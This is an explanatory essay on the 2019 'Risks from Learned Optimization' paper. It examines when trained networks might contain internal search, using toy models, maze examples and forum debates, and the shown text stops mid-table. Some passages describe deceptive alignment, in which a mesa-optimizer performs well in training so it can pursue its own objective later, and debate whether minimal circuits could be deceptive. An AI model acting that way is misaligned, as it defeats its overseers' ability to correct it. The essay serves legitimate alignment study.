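# What the 2019 Learned-Optimization Paper Predicted About Search Inside Neural Networks

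## What the 2019 paper meant by a network that is itself an optimizer

In machine learning, engineers choose an objective, such as a score in a game, and a training procedure adjusts a program until it does well on that objective. Training could produce a program that runs an optimization process of its own, with its own objective. Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for this in June 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked under what circumstances a trained program will be an optimizer, what its objective will be if it is one, and how to align that objective with the one used in training.

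The worry was older than the paper. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, announced the paper in *New paper* (2019), it pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier discussion of "optimization daemons" and to an essay by Paul Christiano. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to retire the word "daemon", which they thought made the thing sound too much like a person. They offered a definition and a list of conditions instead, but did not claim to have found an example. They expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and in their conclusion they called the work "still only speculative".

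### Networks and searches

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and normally stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from an input, so they change with every input. Training usually means gradient descent, which runs the network on some examples, measures how well it did, nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this a great many times. Nobody picks the algorithm that the finished weights carry out, and two networks can give the same answers through quite different computations.

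A hand-written search program has distinct parts that its programmer can point to. A program that plans a route through a maze, for example, first generates candidate sequences of moves. A transition model computes where each sequence leads (a step left from this square ends on that square, or against a wall). A value function scores the resulting position, perhaps by its distance from the exit. A selection step then keeps the candidate with the best score, either to act on it or to extend it further. MuZero, a game-playing system, combines learned and hand-written parts. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger described it as a learned world model and a learned value network with an explicit tree search running over them.

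A network can also solve a maze with heuristics, which are learned rules that map a situation directly to an action. For example, the rule "If there is an opening on the right, take it" gives an action without comparing options. A large enough collection of such rules may play a game very well, and its behavior may look just like planning from the outside.

### The definition and its three requirements

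The 2019 paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for ones that do well by some objective function. The system must also contain that function in explicit form.

The search space is the loosest part of the definition. Its elements can be outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". Any planning algorithm qualifies as an optimizer, and so does gradient descent, which searches over possible weights. The definition therefore doesn't require a transition model, since gradient descent doesn't predict what follows from an action in a world. Planning is the clearest case of internal search, but a network that drafted several answers, scored them and kept the best would also count.

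For a network to be a learned optimizer, its own weights must also carry out the search. The best programs for chess and Go in 2019 used a tree search that programmers had written by hand, guided by a network's learned guesses about good moves and positions. The whole program is an optimizer, but whether the network within it is one remains an open question, because the network could produce its guesses by heuristics alone.

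On AXRP, Filan raised a version of the question of how much search a system must do to count as an optimizer, observing that much of what he does himself is instinct or carrying out earlier decisions. Hubinger replied that comparing all the options before every movement would take far too much computation, and that a system that sometimes uses search to revise its heuristics is still doing search. That seems sensible for people, but it leaves the definition without a threshold, so a network that searches a little, on some inputs, is hard to classify.

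The requirement that the objective be explicitly represented is the most demanding and the least worked out. Something in the computation must score the candidates, and the choice among them must depend on that score. But the paper doesn't describe what an explicit objective would look like in a network's activations, and its glossary uses the weaker phrase "internally-represented". Hubinger and colleagues conceded that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that this, together with how little anyone could see inside networks, would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one. Other researchers have complained that requiring an explicit objective is too narrow.

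### Why a bottle cap is not an optimizer

Optimization could instead be defined by results, so that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan argued that such definitions are too broad, using an example he credits to Abram Demski. A bottle cap meets the definition because it keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would. But the cap is only a rigid object of a certain shape, and the person who designed it did any searching that took place.

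Filan did not find the cap example fully convincing, since a defender of the results-based approach can answer that "rigid object" is a shorter description of a cap than "optimizer" is. So he added a second example, his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. If it worked differently, he would be too ill to earn money, but it would be odd to conclude that his liver is maximizing his bank balance. He wanted a definition that one could check from an algorithm's source code without running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

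Hubinger and colleagues borrowed the example of a bottle cap, which has been optimized to keep water in a bottle but doesn't optimize anything itself. They concluded that whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure" and not of its inputs and outputs as such. Similarly, training optimizes image classifiers very heavily for low error, but the classifiers generally don't optimize anything themselves.

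Filan raised a fair objection to this definition on AXRP. He argued that because gradient descent rewards behaviour and people understand the insides of networks poorly, it should be easier to predict what a trained network does than what it contains. Hubinger answered that two networks could behave the same way in training, one by searching for ways to meet an objective and the other by using a pile of heuristics, and then act very differently in a new situation. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning which internal computations it tends to arrive at when several would score equally well, and reasoning about those biases requires saying what the computation is.

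If the claim is about structure, skilled play cannot settle it, however varied the situations, so researchers have to examine the network's internals. They have two basic tools for this. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as the square a route will cross next, from a network's activations. In a causal intervention, researchers change or remove part of the activations or weights and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Interventions matter because a probe can pick up information that the network carries but never uses.

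Someone can see the parts of an optimizer clearly and still mistake its objective. Filan described to Hubinger a toy program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" actually minimizes it, so the program finds short paths. Hubinger said that the program's real objective is the negative of "my_utility", and that someone who could read the names but not the operations would think it was looking for long paths.

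### Three objectives and a maze with red doors

The paper calls the training process the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between possible networks the base objective. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to choose between its candidate outputs is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective or train a model to supply it, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that produced good scores.

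A system's behavioural objective is what it appears from outside to be pursuing. Hubinger and colleagues identify it with the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its actions, would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. A brick's could be the function that gives 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, which is uninformative. The more interesting cases are systems that have a meaningful behavioural objective but no mesa-objective. Hubinger guessed on AXRP that one example was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. The agents clearly looked as if they were trying to win, but he thought they probably relied on a mix of heuristics, though nobody had checked.

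The paper's main illustration is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Two objectives fit the training equally well:

- 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise (the base objective);
- 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise.

In the training mazes, reaching doors and reaching red objects always earn the same score, so training on that score cannot favour one goal over the other. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may reliably go to the doors (robust alignment), reliably go to the red objects (pseudo-alignment), or flounder. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes pseudo-alignment as the most worrying case, because there the agent's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". The paper named the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the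 inner alignment problem. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.

If the agent goes to the red objects, it may contain a search that scores routes by whether they end at something red. In that case, reaching red objects is its mesa-objective, and was throughout training, when its behaviour was equally consistent with seeking doors. But an agent with no search, only a learned habit of steering towards red, could make the same mistake. It would have the same behavioural objective but no mesa-objective. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is therefore evidence about what a network learned, but rather weak evidence that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

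### What such a network might look like

Hubinger and colleagues used TreeQN, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017), as a concrete example. Many game-playing agents rely on a Q-function, which estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring. TreeQN computes this estimate by building a small tree of possible futures, represented in the network's own compressed description of the game. It did better than comparable agents without the tree on a box-pushing task and a set of Atari games. TreeQN searches because its designers built the search in. They left it to future work to make the transition functions produce interpretable plans, so even when we know that a network plans, we may not be able to read its plans.

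The step from TreeQN to mesa-optimization is a conjecture. A DQN agent is a network trained to output Q-values, with no planning built in. "Risks from Learned Optimization" says that "one could imagine" such an agent learning an algorithm like TreeQN's if the network were expressive enough.

In their other examples, the optimizer comes closer to being learned. A recurrent network passes activations from one time step to the next, which gives it a working memory. Duan and colleagues trained networks of this kind on many environments in a system called RL², as did Wang and colleagues separately, so that the network had to find out within each environment what brought reward. The networks coped with very varied environments without being retrained for each one. Wang and colleagues argued that their network must therefore be running a learning procedure of its own.

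Hubinger and colleagues judged this line of research the closest that existing work came to producing mesa-optimizers, though they reported the results as claims made in the original papers. This caution was reasonable because a network might adapt by following a fixed rule, such as switching habits whenever reward stops, which is a kind of learning but doesn't involve comparing candidates against an objective. On AXRP, Hubinger made a similar point about RL², saying that whether it meets the definition depends on whether the network actually does a search, which nobody could yet determine by looking inside it.

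"Risks from Learned Optimization" clarifies that a mesa-optimizer is the whole trained model, "simply a neural network that is implementing some optimization process", rather than a smaller agent that forms inside the network and works against the rest of it. The base optimizer is normally gradient descent, not an intelligent agent that decides to create a helper. The task also need not have anything to do with optimization. If search appears, it is because search was useful for whatever the training rewarded, such as getting through mazes.

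The prediction mattered mostly because *Risks from Learned Optimization* based its account of deceptive alignment on it. In that scenario, a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective learns that training would alter it if it scored poorly, so it performs well while that threat lasts so that it can pursue its own objective afterwards. The argument requires a network with an internal objective, and the paper gives two main reasons to expect one. Search copes well with varied tasks, and a short search program can produce complicated behaviour.

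## The generalization argument: why varied tasks should favour internal search

Hubinger summarized the first reason on AXRP in 2021, saying that people should expect training to produce models that search because search generalizes. The 2019 paper develops this argument and relates it to the task a model is trained on. There is no reason to expect training on tic-tac-toe to produce search, since a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues contrast tic-tac-toe with human survival on the savanna, which seemed to benefit from optimization inside the brain.

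### Optimization power and where to spend it

The argument starts from the hypothesis that consistently reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimization power. Optimization power is how far a process narrows a space of options, measured in bits, with one bit for each time the process cuts the space in half. Suppose a task has 1,024 possible policies (a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation) and only 32 of them score well enough. A process that has narrowed the space to the best 512 has applied one bit, and it could still settle on a bad policy. It must halve the space five times in total before every remaining policy is good enough. The same reasoning applies when the goal is a good average score instead of a guaranteed minimum.

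The measure is easy to apply to a list of 1,024 items but much harder to apply to a network. Hubinger and colleagues also published this part of the paper as a forum post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), where a reader asked how many times gradient descent halves its search space. Someone replied that you could take the fraction of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network, and count the halvings needed to reach that fraction. If one setting in a million does as well, the answer is about 20 bits. The person replying conceded that this isn't strictly legitimate, because weights vary continuously and the space of all settings has no finite size. The bits discussed below are therefore a way to reason about training rather than measurements from real training runs.

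A system can apply its optimization power at two points. Training can select a network full of finely tuned heuristics, or the trained network can select among its own possible actions at run time. The paper treats the two as substitutes and considers which is the better place to optimize. For many models of 2019, developers used vastly more computation on training than on running the result, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favoured heuristics. They expected reliance on heuristics to stop scaling on some problems, including chess.

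Run-time search can deal with one case at a time. A driver who relies on memorized routes needs one for every pair of addresses she might visit, whereas a driver who can plan from a map only has to work out today's route. Gradient descent is like the first driver. It sets the weights before the network meets a particular instance of the task, so the heuristics it produces have to work for whichever instance turns up. A network that searches can immediately look for the best action in a new situation, while training can only correct the network afterwards. The paper therefore treats a diverse environment as one where finding good policies in advance takes an enormous amount of computation, but finding one for a known instance takes much less.

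Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with evolution, treating it as the base optimizer and organisms as its products. Evolution tunes a plant's behaviour directly and has to spread that tuning over a very wide range of circumstances, so they argue that the behaviour has to be very simple. An animal with a nervous system can behave in more complicated ways because it does some optimization itself, using information about its immediate surroundings. Humans do this well enough to find good policies in environments unlike any their ancestors knew.

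The comparison shows that a selection process with no foresight can produce something that searches. The authors claim little more for it. They call the evolutionary analogy evocative and "to some extent, an existence proof", but don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The comparison is weaker evidence that variety caused search to evolve, because plants and animals differ in many other ways. For example, an organism that can't move has less use for a plan, however varied its surroundings are.

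### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turn the argument into a small model with four quantities:

- N is the number of different instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely distinct policy;
- P is the total optimization power that training applies, in bits, which they take to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps;
- x is the optimization power, in bits, that the trained network applies by its own search in each instance;
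- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a network capable of x bits of search.

Training spends f(x) of its P bits on building the ability to search. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's policy directly, which in practice means heuristics. Each instance needs its own policy, so that tuning has to be divided N ways, and each instance gets (P − f(x))/N. The network's search isn't divided at all, because the network does it afresh each time and points all of it at the current instance. The total for each instance is therefore

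(P − f(x))/N + x.

The model assumes that training finds the x that maximizes this total, subject to f(x) ≤ P, because training can't use more bits than are available.

Calculus gives the answer. Write f′(x) for the marginal cost of search, meaning the number of training bits that one more bit of search would cost. Raising x by one small unit adds one unit to the total directly, but it also takes f′(x)/N away from the tuning that each instance receives. More search is worthwhile as long as f′(x)/N is less than 1. If the marginal cost rises with x, the best value of x (when it lies strictly between zero and the limit set by P) satisfies

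f′(x) = N.

N bits of training spread over N instances give each instance one bit. A bit of search also gives each instance one bit, so it is the better use of training whenever it takes fewer than N bits of training to add.

The paper gives the formula for the total without the condition f′(x) = N. It states only that x will "dominate" the other term as N grows, which a reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* took for a typo. The reply was that this described a limit, in which the total approaches x as N goes to infinity. That is correct for any fixed x, even for a network with a feeble search, so it shows only that the contribution of heuristics shrinks. The paper's conclusion that diversity makes mesa-optimization more favourable requires the best x to increase with N, which follows from f′(x) = N.

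A slightly weaker version holds for any f. Multiplying the total by N gives P − f(x) + Nx, which has its maximum at the same x. Raising N increases this expression more when x is high than when it is low, so the best x never falls as N rises.

### A worked case, and what more training does

The paper contains no numerical example, so the numbers here only illustrate its formula. Let P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x², so that each further bit of search uses more bits of training than the last. The derivative of f is 20x, and setting it equal to N gives x = N/20. The largest possible x is 10, because 10 bits of search would use all 1,000 bits of training.

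| Instances (N) | Best x | Heuristics, bits per instance | Total, bits per instance | Total if the network never searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 400 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

With 20 instances, search supplies about 2% of the total, and a network without it would do almost as well. With 100 instances, it supplies 40%. With 400, the condition f′(x) = N gives x = 20, which would require 4,000 bits, more than the budget allows. Training therefore puts the whole budget into search and reaches only x = 10.

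The total falls from 50.5 bits to 10 as the environment becomes more diverse, although search doesn't make a varied environment easier than a uniform one. The total stops falling above N = 200, where the constraint starts to bind, because a network that relies wholly on search is unaffected by how many other instances exist.

The formula also implies that more training doesn't change the best x, because P does not appear in f′(x) = N. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion. If developers double P to 2,000 at N = 100, the best x stays at 5 and all the extra training goes into heuristics. The total rises to 22.5 bits, and search's share of it drops from 40% to 22%.

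Extra training has a different effect at N = 400, because the budget P is too small to provide all the search that would be worth having. Doubling P raises x from 10 to about 14, and heuristics still get nothing. Search keeps growing until P reaches 4,000 and x reaches 20, after which any further training goes into heuristics. More generally, at a fixed level of diversity, extra training goes into search until the budget no longer limits it, and then into heuristics.

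At least in this model, longer training is therefore a reason to expect more search only if the tasks also become more varied. With this particular f, and as long as the constraint doesn't bind, the share that comes from search depends on N²/P, so doubling diversity offsets quadrupling training. This fits the remark in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that using a lot of compute for training relative to running the trained system favours heuristics. The model leaves out network size, though, and a larger network might make search easier to learn.

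Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected search for a related reason in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he described a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which developers train a system on a huge variety of tasks. He thought gradient descent was too simple and inefficient to do sophisticated learning by itself, so it would have to produce a mesa-optimizer that could. In the toy model, an inefficient training process yields a small P for the effort put in, which raises the share of the total that comes from search. Shah put the chance of a mesa-optimizer at about 70% if AGI arrived within two decades and through essentially current techniques. He gave about 50% to AGI arriving that soon and 30% to 40% to it coming from essentially current techniques. He was very uncertain about all these guesses.

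The quadratic f(x) also makes the transition look smoother than it might be. If every bit of search instead takes the same number of training bits, c, then f(x) = cx. When N is below c, the best choice is no search. When N is above c, the best choice is to use all P training bits for search, which gives x = P/c. When N equals c, every split gives the same total. With c = 50 and P = 1,000, an environment of 49 instances produces only heuristics, and one of 51 produces 20 bits of search and no heuristics.

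Something close to this threshold seems at least as plausible as the smooth curve. A working search procedure may be hard to learn but easy to run for longer once learned, in which case training would produce no search until N was large enough to make learning it worthwhile. The paper doesn't specify the shape of f, so it doesn't predict whether search should appear gradually or suddenly. Hubinger and colleagues later call it an "observation" that diverse environments seem to make mesa-optimization more likely, and they suggest keeping training tasks narrow as a precaution. At that stage the claim was a deduction from a toy model, which experiments that vary task diversity can test. They did call the model's simplifying assumptions questionable, and readers of the forum post criticized several of them.

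### Whether search costs the same to learn everywhere

The model assumes that f depends on x and not on N, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same wherever it is applied. Finding a network capable of 5 bits of search should therefore take about as much training in a varied environment as in a uniform one.

A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* called this "blatantly false" unless only agents like AIXI count as optimizers. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, and no real computer could run it. Practical search depends on knowledge of the domain. If training has already narrowed down which options are worth considering, that knowledge must be built into the search, or the network will repeat the work at run time.

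The commenter's example was satisfiability, the computer science problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. No known method is fast on all formulas, but there is a fast one for formulas whose clauses each have only two terms. A search procedure that exploits this structure is far better on those formulas than a generic one, although it is a different procedure and has to be found first.

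One author agreed that f would vary with the environment and said the claim of complete independence should be removed. The paper's footnote now says "relatively independent". The author argued in defence that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they require, and much less in how hard it is to obtain a given amount. The commenter replied that they had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the discussion ended there.

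Suppose the amount of the budget that search needs grows in proportion to the number of instances, so that f is N times some function g(x). The total becomes P/N − g(x) + x, and the best x satisfies g′(x) = 1. This condition doesn't include N, so a more diverse environment doesn't favour more search. If the budget is tight, it even leads to less search, since the same x now uses more of the budget. The argument survives as long as the amount needed for each extra unit of search rises more slowly than N, which is a much weaker assumption than the one in the original footnote. Neither side offered evidence about how fast it rises. The driver example suggests that it rises slowly, because planning on one city's map is much like planning on another's, but it would rise faster for a network that must also learn to read every kind of map.

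### Whether every instance needs its own policy

The division by N assumes that training on one instance doesn't help with any other. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* doubted this because of pre-training, in which a model is first trained on broad data so that it can later learn a specific task from little data. The commenter argued that this general stage of training seems to become more worthwhile as the number of tasks grows, the reverse of what the toy model implies. The example was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which did very well across many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. The commenter wasn't sure, but thought the toy model was wrong to assume completely distinct policies.

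This result depends heavily on the assumption that all tuning must be divided among the instances. Suppose instead that 10% of the tuning helps in every instance and only the other 90% is divided. Each bit of tuning is then worth 0.1 + 0.9/N bits to each instance, instead of 1/N. This stays above 0.1 however large N becomes, so one bit of search is never worth more than 10 bits of training. With f(x) = 10x², the best x is below half a bit for every N. At N = 400 and P = 1,000, where the original model put everything into search, training now supplies more than 99% of the total.

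Hubinger and colleagues could answer that they meant N to count instances that need distinct policies, not tasks, so if one policy serves for all of GPT-2's tasks, N is small there. This answer defends the model but makes it less useful, because nobody can then infer a large N from a training set that looks varied. They acknowledge that N is vague. One environment might keep the same broad features while its details change at random, and another might contain two broad categories with little variation inside each. It isn't clear which has the larger N. They suggest holding diversity constant at every level but one and asking what happens as that one changes. That is enough to compare two similar environments, but not to tell whether a given real environment is past the point where search becomes advantageous.

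The assumption also treats search and heuristics unequally, because a network in the model learns to search once and reuses that ability in every instance, but can't reuse any heuristic. Real heuristics are often reusable. For example, avoiding walls helps in any maze. The generalization argument is strongest when the instances of a task share few features, or the network has already learned the shared ones, and what remains differs from instance to instance.

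### Whether a network can judge its options in a new situation

Another objection, raised in a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, was that search generalizes well only if the system can accurately determine what its options are, what each would lead to, and how good those consequences would be. The commenter thought it "extremely unclear" that a mesa-optimizer could do all of this well enough.

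Board games hide the difficulty of predicting what an action will lead to. AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has the rules built in, so its search can always compute the result of a move. The commenter pointed out that developers had not used AlphaZero's approach for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, where a system has no such perfect simulator, and that the agents' ability there seemed to come mostly from training. The commenter allowed that those agents might have learned to search internally without anyone being able to tell. MuZero does search with a learned model, but only through its hand-written tree search.

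The authors treated the disagreement as one of degree, arguing that in a sufficiently diverse environment, heuristics do pretty well, adding some optimization does better, and adding more does better still. The commenter accepted that search could improve performance but held that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Neither position establishes how accurate a learned search would be in unfamiliar conditions.

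In the toy model, every bit of search counts in full. If the network's predictions were wrong so often that only half of its selection effort went towards outcomes that were actually good, the condition for the best x would become f′(x) = N/2, and at N = 100 the best x would fall from 5 to 2.5. A constant discount like this doesn't change the direction of the argument. But errors are likely to be worst in the instances least like those in training, where search was supposed to have its advantage. A network could avoid the errors by learning a transition model and a value function that are accurate everywhere, but the optimization needed to learn them would count towards f. That amount would presumably rise with the variety of the environment, which again raises the doubt about whether f is independent of N.

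### What search costs at run time

The model includes a penalty for search only during training. A footnote in the paper says that x must have a maximum, because a network has limited computation when it runs, but below that maximum, running the search carries no penalty. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, objects to this kind of assumption. When computation and memory are limited, a search uses some that the network could have used to run a better policy, and the post suggests that the best program within given limits may well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

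How damaging this is depends on how much the displaced heuristics contributed. If every instance needs its own policy, heuristics contribute little in a very diverse environment, and a network loses little by using its computation to search. In the worked case at N = 400, a network without search gets only 2.5 bits per instance, so even a search that uses a lot of computation could be an improvement. If instances share much of their structure, heuristics stay useful however many instances there are, and search takes up computation that could have done useful work.

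## The compression argument: why a preference for short programs should favour internal search

The second reason to expect search concerns program length, and it can apply even without variety in training. Hubinger and colleagues observe that performing well on some tasks requires a very complex policy. Training processes are generally biased towards learned algorithms of low complexity, so they will tend to favour a compressed version of that policy. Search is one way to compress it. A mesa-optimizer is "a highly-compressed version of whatever policy it ends up implementing", because its weights only have to contain a way of finding good actions, not the actions themselves.

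Complexity here means description length, the number of bits needed to specify a program in some language. Short descriptions are scarce in any language. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard result that at most 2^k predictors can have a description length of k bits or less. Ten bits can therefore specify at most 1,024 programs, and most complex policies have no short description. A policy has one only if it contains some regularity that can be used to shorten its description in that language.

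Chess, Go and shogi have this kind of regularity. They have a vast number of possible positions, but the same strategy of tree search guided by heuristics works well in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues contrast these games with a classifier trained on random noise, which has no regularity to compress. The compression argument depends on structure shared between instances, which was a problem for the generalization argument because it made heuristics reusable. A program that works out the important features of its environment at run time is shorter still, because it needs less information about them in advance.

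### One maze, memorized or solved

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a single maze. The learned program is trained only on this maze, which it receives as input, and must output a path from start to finish. It could memorize every turn or contain a general procedure for finding a path through any maze.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the route through a maze passes 500 junctions, each with two ways to go. Every turn takes one bit to record, so memorizing the route takes 500 bits. Suppose also that a general maze solver takes 2,000 bits. For one maze, the memorized route is much shorter, and a preference for short programs works against search. For four such mazes, the memorized routes also take 2,000 bits, ignoring the few bits needed to tell the mazes apart. A fifth maze makes the solver the shorter program.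 The solver's length never changes, because the walls are given as input and don't count as part of the program.

One maze with 2,000 junctions reaches the same break-even point. The argument therefore doesn't require diverse training data. It depends on the total length of the policy that the program would otherwise have to store, which can be as great for one long task as for many short ones. In the toy model of diversity, by contrast, a single instance favours search only if producing a bit of search takes less than a bit of training.

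Both programs get full marks on the training maze, so the score doesn't favour the solver. Only the preference for short programs does, so Hubinger and colleagues add the condition that this preference must be "strong enough". Even then, they say only that training might produce a mesa-optimizer.

A program can also solve mazes without either memorizing turns or searching. The rule "keep your right hand on the wall" leads to the exit of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, and encoding it would surely take far fewer than 2,000 bits. It compares no routes and contains no objective. The single-maze example therefore shows that some general rule will be shorter than a long enough list of turns, but that rule need not be a search. The case for search is stronger when simple rules fail, for instance if the program has to output the shortest path.

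A rule that is often wrong can also save bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression in two parts, a description of the rule and a description of the data given the rule. Suppose "turn right" takes 10 bits to describe and is correct at 90% of the junctions. Recording where it fails takes about 0.47 bits per junction, so the rule and its corrections take about 245 bits for the 500-junction maze. They remain shorter than the solver until the maze has about 4,240 junctions, instead of 2,000.

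Kasetty and colleagues predict that this pattern holds in general. As the data grow, a learner should drop a simple shortcut for a complex feature only when the complex feature shortens the encoding of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, neural networks switched features in the same order as an optimal two-part compressor. This result supports the trade-off that the maze example assumes, although the benchmark tested which features networks rely on and didn't look for search.

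### Where the pressure comes from

Hubinger and colleagues thought that almost all training processes would have some simplicity bias. Engineers add some of it deliberately by putting a penalty on the weights (regularization), using the same weights in several places (weight sharing), or leaving many weights out (sparse connections). Some of it comes from the architecture itself, and the paper cited evidence that networks tend to fit a simple function to their training data even without regularization. A network's size also limits how complex a function it can represent, which pushes training to get as much performance as possible out of the available weights. However, a larger network can represent more kinds of search.

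Evolution faces a further pressure towards compression, which Hubinger and colleagues call an information funnel. It selects DNA, which directs the growth of a brain with far more connections than the genome has letters. A genome can't list those connections one by one, so it has to contain compact instructions for producing them. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it adjusts each weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues thought one might appear if a system learned a single policy for designing network architectures and had to use it on many problems.

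This is a problem for the comparison with evolution, because if the funnel is part of the reason that brains search, human planning is weaker evidence about what gradient descent will produce. Hubinger and colleagues found it plausible that the program with the shortest source code for a task would be an optimizer, but thought it less clear how far realistic training processes would select for one.

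### Running time and the minimal-circuit conjecture

Search programs are short but can take a long time to run. A maze solver may have to explore many dead ends, whereas a memorized route needs only one look-up per junction. Hubinger and colleagues expect training that penalizes running time to do more of the computation in advance and store the results as heuristics. They therefore hypothesized that penalizing description length favours mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time disfavours them.

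"Risks from Learned Optimization" takes the second half of this hypothesis to its limit in a speculative conjecture that no minimal-depth or minimal-size boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which determines how long it takes to run if gates work in parallel. A program can repeat an instruction a million times without getting longer, but a circuit needs new gates for each repetition, so search loses much of the advantage it has as a short program.

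The idea came from *Open question*, a 2018 post in which Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a system with goals of its own that predicts well because only good predictors survive. He suspected that it could not. If the circuit does complicated reasoning to decide whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well, which would also prevent it from ever deciding otherwise. He expected a proof to be difficult, partly because a daemon's computation might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit from it.

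Christiano's intuition is that a smaller circuit could leave out reasoning about whether to do the task. This is weaker than the 2019 conjecture, because a maze solver that just looks for the exit has no such reasoning to leave out. To rule out that solver, someone would have to show that a smaller circuit can find the route without comparing alternatives.

Hubinger argued for the opposite answer to Christiano's question a few months after the paper, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019). He considered tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". The fastest way to solve all such tasks may be to run some machine learning, which searches for a good model and then applies it. The smallest circuit for all these tasks combined must then contain that learning procedure. The procedure is the fastest way to find a model, but the model it finds need not be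 the fastest one for its task. If the model behaves deceptively on even one task, so does the smallest circuit.

A giant look-up table could in principle replace the learning procedure. Hubinger answered that a table needs more entries for every additional problem, while a learning procedure takes a constant amount of time per problem, so the table must eventually require more resources.

One commenter was not persuaded that the circuit would have to learn anything. The commenter argued that people use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write the direct program, which would be faster. Requiring the circuit to be as fast as possible should therefore replace any search with its result. Hubinger replied that he doubted anything would beat a method like gradient descent for finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function (roughly, a bowl-shaped one). The commenter conceded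 that a look-up table would not work for infinitely many inputs, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster than learning.

Nobody in the exchange proved either view. Hubinger assumed that for some set of tasks the minimal circuit searches. That assumption contradicts the 2019 conjecture, so the argument gives a reason to doubt the conjecture but doesn't refute it. Another commenter pointed out that the formal proof never uses the assumption about search. It shows only that if a minimal circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, so can a minimal circuit for a single task. A later reviewer of Christiano's post called Hubinger's work "a promising framework for a negative answer".

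The conjecture is more plausible for depth than for size. If gates can take any number of inputs, three layers are enough to store a look-up table, which leaves no room for step-by-step search. But the table might need an astronomical number of gates, so this argument doesn't support the conjecture for circuits of minimal size.

### Whether gradient descent favours short programs

The August 2022 forum post against inner search disputes the premise that training prefers short programs. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something, ignores running time. The post's example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program there is, but it is far too slow for long lists.

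According to the post, people find short programs natural because programmers' time usually costs more than computers' time. When training a network, by contrast, engineers fix the amount of computation beforehand, perhaps 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within that limit. A shorter algorithm doesn't make the network smaller, and according to the post, gradient descent probably doesn't select for short descriptions nearly strongly enough to make up for the computation a search needs.

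The objection is stronger for programs that loop. An ordinary feedforward network passes an input through its layers once, so it can't return to an earlier layer and reuse its weights. Suppose 1,800 of the maze solver's 2,000 bits encode a step that it repeats once for each junction on the route. A feedforward network would need a separate copy of that step for every repetition.

| Task | Memorized routes, bits | Solver with a loop, bits | Solver without a loop, bits |
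|---|---|---|---|
| 1 maze, 500 junctions | 500 | 2,000 | 900,200 |
| 1 maze, 2,000 junctions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,600,200 |
| 4 mazes, 500 junctions each | 2,000 | 2,000 | 900,200 |
| 2,000 mazes, 500 junctions each | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 900,200 |

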